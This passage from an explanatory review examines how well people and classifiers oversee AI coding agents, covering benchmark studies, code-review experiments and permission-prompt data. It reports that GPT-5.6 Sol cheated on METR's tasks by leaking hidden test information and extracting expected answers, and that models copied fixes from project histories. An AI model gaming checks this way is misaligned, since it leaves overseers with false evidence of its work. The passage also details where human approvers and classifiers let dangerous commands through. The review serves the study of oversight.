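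The study's artificial conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Maintainers could not run the tests or their usual automated checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But each agent had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get, so METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, and later models may do better.

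METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. When it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's 59.4% figure comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were neither randomly sampled nor chosen because they looked suspicious.

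### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check by exploiting a weakness in it. METR measures models partly by their 50% time horizon. It gives a model a set of tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says there are over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

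In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

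METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

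The three calculations cover the same model behaviour and differ only in how they treat the cheating. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having noticed the cheating, because an undetected exploit would count as a success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate here may not apply to other work. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

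Sometimes a model passes the tests because it had access to the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

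A copied fix harms the benchmark, but it may be fine for someone who just wants working code. Code written to fit a leaked test is more dangerous because it may do nothing useful outside the test. Both pass the tests, so a reviewer would have to read the agent's record of its work to tell them apart.

### Conventions that the code does not show

Some errors are visible only to people who know the rules of a particular trade. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, studied such errors in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. He planted bugs in short functions and asked AI models to review the code. Each of his three experiments used five functions with one bug per function, and each model reviewed every function five times. For comparison, he wrote scenarios, which are examples of required behaviour in structured English that a computer can run as tests.

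In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as forgetting that most century years are not leap years. Claude found every bug in every review.

The second used code that was wrong only because it broke a convention of insurance, tax, aviation, venture capital or bond markets. During a first run, Zietsman noticed that the functions' descriptions included the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. He replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and started again. Claude then found three of the bugs in all five reviews and a fourth bug in four of them. It never found the fifth, in which the code estimated interest rates between two dates with a straight line where bond traders use a different curve. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the calculation correct.

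The three bugs that Claude always found had visible signs in the code. For instance, a hard-coded 365 in a calculation about days looks suspicious to a programmer.

The third experiment used five new bugs and four AI reviewers, for a total of 100 reviews. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found each bug.

| What the function did | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
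| Calculated an aircraft's final fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigned a time to the correct "gas day" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checked the order of a patient's diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculated an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of the reviewers noticed that the diagnosis function broke the published rule that codes for external causes of injury cannot be the main diagnosis. The fuel function gave jets a reserve of 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30, the reverse of the international rule, and Claude stated in all five reviews that this was the correct rule. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five reviews, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

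The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman had written them to target those bugs. He calls this an unfair advantage and describes his results as "directional, not statistically significant". The sample is effectively smaller than 100 reviews, because all twenty failures on the diagnosis rule concern one bug. Two of the four reviewers also ran on Anthropic models. The results do support the modest conclusion that a reviewer who reliably finds ordinary bugs can still miss an error when the relevant rule is neither in the code nor in the reviewer's knowledge. All the reviewers were AI models, and a hospital billing clerk might have spotted the diagnosis error immediately.

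Zietsman points out that a public experiment cannot test the purest version of the problem, a rule in a company's unpublished policy document. The service accounts in the earlier website example are close to it. He also accepts that a scenario, like any other specification, can be wrong.

### Faults in formally verified systems

Even software with machine-checked proofs can still have errors of this kind. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, with computer-checked proofs that its central parts met their specification. The researchers read the code and ran it while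 deliberately duplicating network messages and causing disk errors.

They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that check the proofs. Most of the bugs were therefore false assumptions about the world outside the proof, the W in Zave and Jackson's scheme. Verdi's developers, for example, had assumed that one read from the network would always deliver a whole request. When a read delivered only part of one, the server crashed. Chapar was designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

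The bugs in the specifications were harder to notice because nothing visibly went wrong. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because in their understanding the property they had set out to prove did not include carrying out requests exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug anyway, since applications generally expect that behaviour. Both groups were experts reading the same formal specification, and they disagreed about what it should have required.

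The other specification bug was in a sample program for Chapar that uploaded a photo and then a post about it. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it repeated the check it had just made that the post was there, so the second check could never fail. One of the tool bugs was worse in principle, because IronFleet's build tool could report that any code had passed verification, even code containing a false assertion, if the program that searches for proofs crashed.

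The proofs did seem to prevent the errors they were meant to prevent. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were generally much larger and had far more users and features. Still, they plausibly explain the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems by noting that a proven component can violate its proven properties only if the code has a mistake and the specification or the checking tool has another mistake that hides it.

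Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for gaps in a specification by disabling random parts of the program and checking whether verification still succeeds. Depending on the starting function, it took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to disable IronFleet's handling of repeated requests without failing verification. A reviewer can do something similar by hand with ordinary tests. On the website with service accounts, the reviewer could delete the line that exempts those accounts and run the tests again. If they still pass, no test covers the exemption. But this only works if somebody has already thought of the exemption and written it into the code.

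## Experiments on how well people find faults in code

A reviewer who never thinks of testing for a fault may still notice it while reading. Some experimenters plant defects in code to measure how often this happens. Others ask people to write code with an AI assistant, then check which faults they let through. In nearly all of these experiments, a good programmer could recognise the faults without knowing anything about the person who wanted the code.

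### What reviewers find in human-written code

Much of code review concerns things other than whether the program works. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis by Mäntylä and Lassenius, in which 77% of the issues that reviewers raised were about how easy the code would be to maintain, such as poor documentation or clumsy structure, and 23% were about what the program did. Developers also review each other's code to share knowledge and keep up with their team's work.

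In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers reviewed short programs alone, with no AI help. In the median review, they found half of the planted faults. Fagan's inspections found 80% in some cases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Fagan's inspectors worked in teams and most of the planted faults concerned maintainability. By the researchers' percentages, about 14 of the 48 planted faults were errors in what the program did. Still, the reviewers were professionals who spent an average of 42 minutes on each program, and no program was longer than 528 lines.

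What reviewers find also depends on what they see first. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 practitioners and students review a change that affected several files, and varied the order of the files. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early. Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants comments from an existing review before they began. The comments helped them find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Both studies are among nine earlier controlled experiments on code review listed by Tufano and colleagues, three of which measured how well reviewers understood a change rather than how many faults they found.

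### Starting from a machine's review

Many companies now have an AI model comment on a change before a person reads it. Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects the human reviewer. Their 29 participants averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one were professional developers. The study used six programs, each with a Java and a Python version, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of noughts and crosses. The researchers planted between one and seven faults in each version and avoided obvious ones, such as bugs that crash the program.

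Each participant reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked from scratch. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, add to or discard. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told participants it was automatically generated. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

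| | From scratch | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues than those who worked from scratch, but typically no more of the planted faults. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the planted faults on average, and the reviewers added very few, though they added about five other issues per review. One fault that GPT-4 missed was in a program that converts numbers between formats. The program used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers, so it would convert every hexadecimal number above 7 incorrectly.

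The extra issues were mostly minor. Two developers who had not taken part in the experiment rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, while the additional issues averaged 1.8 when people found them from scratch and 1.6 when GPT-4 found them. The raters agreed only moderately, though they gave opposite extreme ratings to only 5% of the issues. One of GPT-4's low-rated comments praised a piece of code as sound and suggested explaining it in more detail.

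The machine's review also changed where people looked. Together, the reviewers working from scratch commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in both conditions, but reviewers who had the same machine review tended to comment on the same places. A team that asks two people to review a change so that each can catch what the other misses may therefore gain less if both start from the same machine review.

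The experiment was small, so its finding that reviewers with GPT-4's help found no more planted faults is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted fault is almost zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled those odds. The time results are also uncertain, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 measurements as errors. The experiment doesn't support the idea that an automated review saves time, but it doesn't show that one wastes time either. Reviewers with GPT-4's help found the same share of planted faults as those without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the result when it describes it as showing that automated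 reviews are counterproductive.

GPT-4 is also an old model, and AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs. The complete review suggests how people would use a better AI reviewer. Participants kept all of its comments and so reported nearly all of the planted faults, but they still took time to check each comment against the code. Since every comment about a planted fault was correct, this condition can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong comment.

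Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before they see the machine's comments, but they did not test that order, and developers might not like it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, reviewed two real pull requests. An AI assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible concerns, while in the other it only answered questions. The developers generally preferred the assistant that went first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers measured preferences and did not count faults, so the developers may have preferred the arrangement that narrows their attention.

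### Accepting an assistant's suggestions

Someone who writes code with an AI assistant is also the code's first reviewer, because they decide which suggestions to keep. Several experiments have measured how secure the resulting code is. The results depend on both the quality of the suggestions and how carefully people checked them, so a difference between groups doesn't directly measure reviewing skill.

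The best-known of these experiments is now mainly of historical interest. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the group with the assistant wrote secure code. When adding a record to a database, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field, compared with 7% of the other group, which was only one person.

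One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message, which is a way of proving who sent it. The participant fixed a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The code worked but wasn't secure. Most of the insecure answers to this task used a poor source of random numbers, and testing whether the signature works would not reveal this.

Perry and colleagues' conclusion that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code is stronger than their statistics support. Across all five tasks, controlling for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the separate models for each task, no difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several tasks.

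On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. When asked whether they had solved the encryption task securely, participants whose code was insecure gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not. Among participants with the assistant, those who wrote secure answers trusted it less than those who wrote insecure ones.

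Other experiments have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found at most 10% more critical security bugs with an assistant. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals, and found that code written with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was more secure on the harder problem and no different on the easier one. However, when Oh and colleagues gave some of 30 professionals a tool altered to suggest insecure code, those developers were more likely to write insecure code. Many evidently did not catch the bad suggestions.

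In the largest of these experiments, programs written with AI scored higher on security than those written without it, the opposite of Perry's result. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers, mostly freelancers, and asked them to build part of a website where users register, log in and save links. A third could use the free version of Google's Gemini, a third could use the paid version, and a third worked without AI. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each common type of vulnerability it avoided. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between the paid version and no AI came close.

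Gemini seems to have helped with some faults and not others. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with it. But around 95% of programs in both conditions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. More experienced programmers scored higher, although the size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives two different figures. Developers with a background in security did not score higher. Jost and colleagues ran the study remotely and had to rely on participants to report which tools they had used.

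*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what people fail to notice. In the study, 44 professional developers each did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and knew that the researchers would assess security. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

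None of the programs that the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. All 44 connection programs omitted a check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, which would let an attacker pose as that server. Yet only four of the 44 participants disagreed when asked whether they had solved the connection task securely, and only seven did so for the Gmail task. Copilot had no significant effect on these answers, whereas Perry's participants were more overconfident with an assistant. "Fully secure" is a strict standard, and a developer who answered "neutral" did not count as having recognised a problem. Still, most participants failed to recognise insecure code even when they had written it themselves.

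The missing certificate check is hard to notice because no line of code is faulty, so a reviewer has to know that the check should be there. Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished the task without acting on any of them. Afterwards, the researchers reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that allowed an outdated security protocol, and added the certificate check to 42% of the programs that lacked it. For the Gmail task, it still didn't mention three of the missing protections. Asking for a general security review can therefore reveal faults that the person hadn't thought of, but it may miss others.

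These experiments all used assistants that people consulted while programming. When an agent writes most of the code, developers may put off more of their thinking about security until the code is written. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combines interviews with observed coding sessions, found that 15 professional engineers had begun to consider security more when reviewing code and less when writing it. The sample is too small to show how common this is. If it is common, a reviewer's failure to notice a missing check matters more, because the author may not have thought about it either.

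### Code that does something other than its description

A reviewer who knows what a function should do still has to work out what it actually does. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested how well 32 university students who had taken one programming course could do this. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs, then read code that the model Code Llama had written for the same problem and predicted the code's output. Half of the code was wrong, and the researchers told the students that the code might contain bugs.

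The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the code. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code more often than they succeeded. They did significantly worse when the code had a bug.

One task was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cab" and "fed", a correct function returns "bac" and "def". One of the faulty versions reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "cab" and "fed". A student who answered "bac" and "def" for that version would have given the output the description called for instead of the code's actual output. Twenty-nine of the 32 students made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the same answer for the description and the code when the code did something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code worked as described.

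Zi and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation, but their experiment can't distinguish it from difficulty understanding the code. Eighteen students said the code used Python features they didn't know, and a student who can't follow the code may rely on the description as the best available guess. The students didn't read any human-written code for comparison, so the results don't show that AI code is harder to read.

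Professionals would surely do better on such short functions, but the students are a reasonable stand-in for some of the people who now approve agents' work. The manager of the coffee company, for example, knows what the deletion job is for but may know no more programming than the students do. A reviewer who can't follow the code is likely to rely on the agent's summary, which describes what the code should do.

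### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

If reviewers trust AI code too much, labelling it might make them more careful. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of a label without changing the code. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI assistants were common, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. Each section carried the label for some participants but not for others, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

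Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. For one complex section of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. For very short sections it made little difference. The researchers also measured the length of people's eye movements, because someone reading line by line makes shorter jumps than someone scanning. The label had no measurable effect on this. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements gave no evidence of closer reading.

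The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of them the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. An earlier eye-tracking study that they cite found that people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. This is a correlation, and people may have looked longer because they had already noticed something odd.

Besides naming the author, the label highlighted the section and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as documentation to help them understand the code, and two as both. On one labelled function, the prompt was for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin but the function's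 own description referred to Fahrenheit, so a reviewer who compared the two could see that one of them was wrong.

Twenty participants said the label had not changed their standards. The other 12 said it had, in different ways. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A company that labels AI code to make reviewers look for logical errors may therefore lead those who trust AI more, and most need the reminder, to look for them less.

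Other researchers have found that the supposed author affects how people read code. In an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues describe, reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when they believed that a machine had written the patch. That could be sensible if the tests are independent of the code, but not if an agent wrote both, as in the coffee company's case. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) mentions an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who used medical imaging as well as eye tracking and also found that reviewers' behavior depended on who they thought the author was.

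### Is plausible code harder to review?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that people need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. A programmer working on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it before making a change, or the change probably won't work. With AI, a programmer can get a change that passes the automated tests without understanding the code. Nothing forces them to check their understanding, so they have to judge it for themselves.

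Spinellis thinks people judge this badly. He cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it because they would need the same skill to assess themselves. He also cites the "illusion of explanatory depth". In the original experiments, people thought they understood how devices such as sewing machines worked until they had to explain them. He expects the same to happen with algorithms and software designs.

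He then argues that people make mistakes in many ways, such as losing attention or misapplying a rule, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often notice them. But a language model produces likely continuations of text, so even its faulty code tends to look right, and automation bias makes the reviewer less inclined to check it.

Spinellis cites no experiments on code review, but some of those described above are relevant to his argument. The results of Mousavi and colleagues fit his point about understanding. In their experiment, 91% of participants with Copilot completed the Gmail task, compared with 45% of those without it. Copilot helped many people finish who would otherwise have got stuck, but it did not make their code significantly more secure. The people who succeeded without Copilot also wrote insecure code, however, so getting a program to work is a weak test of understanding.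 The same experiment supports his claim that programmers misjudge their own code, though it provides little evidence that AI makes this worse.

These experiments don't test the claim that plausible code hides its faults. Researchers could test it by putting the same fault into two versions of a program, one in an AI model's style and one in a person's, and comparing the miss rates without telling reviewers who wrote which. Khojah and colleagues instead kept the code the same and changed the supposed author, so they measured the effect of the label rather than the style of the code. Some of their participants' comments suggest an effect opposite to the one claimed. A game developer said he would assume a human had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI would stand out immediately. If many reviewers think this way, they may excuse a person's odd code and question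 a machine's. That would only help them find faults that make code look odd, however, and Spinellis is worried about faults in code that looks normal.

### Faults that depend on what the person wanted

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers judged what counted as a fault by a standard they could look up or work out from the program.

| Experiment | How the researchers identified a fault |
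|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | They planted it, using a published classification of review issues |
| Perry and colleagues | They compared the code with accepted security practice |
| Jost and colleagues | They looked for five common types of vulnerability |
| Mousavi and colleagues | They used a published list of ways to misuse security components |
| Zi and colleagues | They compared each prediction with the code's real output |
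| Khojah and colleagues | They planted faults but did not score how many people found |

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers could find code that was correct and secure but did something the requester didn't want. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that needed no specialist knowledge so that any experienced developer could review them. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it left reviewers almost no room to misunderstand what somebody wanted. Everyone knows what a stopwatch should do, for example.

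Faults of intent are also hard to plant. If the researchers describe the person's purpose in full, participants only have to compare the code with that description, as they would with a specification. If the researchers leave out the purpose, participants can find the fault only by guessing. A useful experiment would have to vary how much reviewers know about it, for example by showing some of them the conversation that led to the request, and compare how many faults each group finds.

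This gap probably matters more in companies than in open-source projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected past bugs from open-source projects and from one large company's private code, and found that the company's bugs were far more likely to be impossible to infer from the diff. Finding many of these bugs takes knowledge of the rest of the project rather than of what someone wanted, but a reviewer who sees only a short, self-contained program will encounter neither kind.

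The participants who checked code against the prompt in Khojah's experiment came closest to reviewing for intent. They had what they believed were the requester's words, so they could have noticed if a function did something else. The same check would not have revealed a problem with the website's deletion job, because its code fits the owner's words, "remove inactive users".

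## Approving an agent's actions: a controlled test and usage logs

A permission prompt calls for a quicker judgement than a code review does. The person sees one command, often while doing other work, and the agent waits for an answer. Psychologists studied similar decisions in cockpits and hospitals long before coding agents existed.

People who rely on automated systems can make two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug that a computer suggested. Approving a dangerous command because the agent proposed it is an error of commission.

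Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and found both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not fix this. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) were more hopeful in *Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. They listed training among the possible remedies, along with holding users accountable and giving them information instead of a recommendation. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias.

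### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

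Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the other 910 approved it. With a sample this large, chance would move the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a setting in which a language model, instead of the person, decides whether an action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts where tester and classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining counts.

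| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people as a second check behind the classifier would have helped very little in this test, cutting the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of six.

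Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop may be due to fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

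The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results to justify turning it on by default. The post doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' tasks. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed the environment was disposable. A developer with a live database might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were chosen to be obvious.

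Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused the ordinary prompts, which makes the 13.6% hard to interpret. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, they could tell at least some dangerous commands from safe ones, but if they refused 14%, they did no better than chance. The classifier's 89% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it lets ordinary work through, which Anthropic measured separately.

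The test checked whether people would catch dangerous commands, not whether they would notice that an agent had misunderstood what someone wanted. A clearly dangerous command is wrong for almost any purpose, so a tester could recognise it without knowing what anyone wanted. By contrast, the coffee company's manager expected to see the command `python purge_accounts.py`. People who approve a plainly destructive command seem unlikely to stop at one that looks routine, though someone working on their own project could at least compare it with their purpose.

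Anthropic's analysis of real sessions comes a little closer to measuring what users wanted. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model rate how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data.

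### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In everyday use, people approve almost all of a coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report on one week of interactive command-line sessions with Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or editing a file), and users approved 97.1% of the requests. Users therefore refused about one tool call in 220.

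Anthropic says that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it, because it also depends on how many of the prompts deserved a refusal. If *d* is the share of prompts that propose an unwanted action, *m* the share of unwanted actions that the reviewer lets through, and *f* the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, then

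approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*

Suppose *d* is 1% (an invented figure), so 100 of 10,000 prompts propose something unwanted. Three very different reviewers could each approve 97% of the prompts.

| Reviewer | Unwanted actions refused (of 100) | Acceptable actions refused (of 9,900) | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 210 | 97% | 10% |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 14 | 286 | 97% | 86% |
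| Refuses at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 97% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these prompts, more than any of the three. The approval rate is informative only if unwanted actions are common. For example, if 6% of prompts were for unwanted actions and people refused only 3% of prompts, at least half of the unwanted actions would get through.

Nobody has published the true share of unwanted actions, but automated reviewers, which don't get tired, give a rough idea of how many a check would find. Kiro has a feature that passes actions to a language model when the user's own rules don't cover them. In a week of use inside Amazon, the model approved roughly 97% of those actions without asking anyone, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. These programs approve nearly everything too, so a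 high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are inattentive. The evidence of inattention comes from the planted commands, where the experimenters knew the right answer.

The logs also leave out many decisions, because people can switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. For Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with every tool trusted. The approval rates cover only the remaining prompts, so they may entirely exclude the people who trusted the agent most.

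### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan arrives before the work starts and describes in ordinary language what the person will get. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because no work is lost.

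But as with permission prompts, the rejection rate depends partly on how often the agent is wrong, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Someone can also reject a plan to add a detail they forgot, or because reading it changed their mind, as Boehm would have expected. The rejection rate shows that people use plan approval to change what the agent will do. It does not show how many accepted plans contained a mistake like the one in the coffee company's plan, where "inactive" meant "has not logged in".

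### How approval changes with experience

People let an agent act without asking more often as they get used to it. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to a summary by Blockchain News. Growing trust may not explain all of the rise. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as published in The Greek Courier, notes that some people may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they learned the product.

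Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports interruptions in about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action, so the main way to object is to interrupt. A person can halt a long refactoring halfway through and lose little, but a command that deletes a database table may finish before anyone has read it.

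These figures compare new users with people who had kept using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions, so the experienced group leaves out those who had a bad experience and gave up. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people stopped the agent at the right moments. To learn that, somebody would have to go through the sessions and identify when users should have stepped in.

Later, in August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for several of its plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Many users now decide on an action only when the classifier refers it back to them. Kiro's equivalent was off by default when it launched in November.

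### What the automated approver misses

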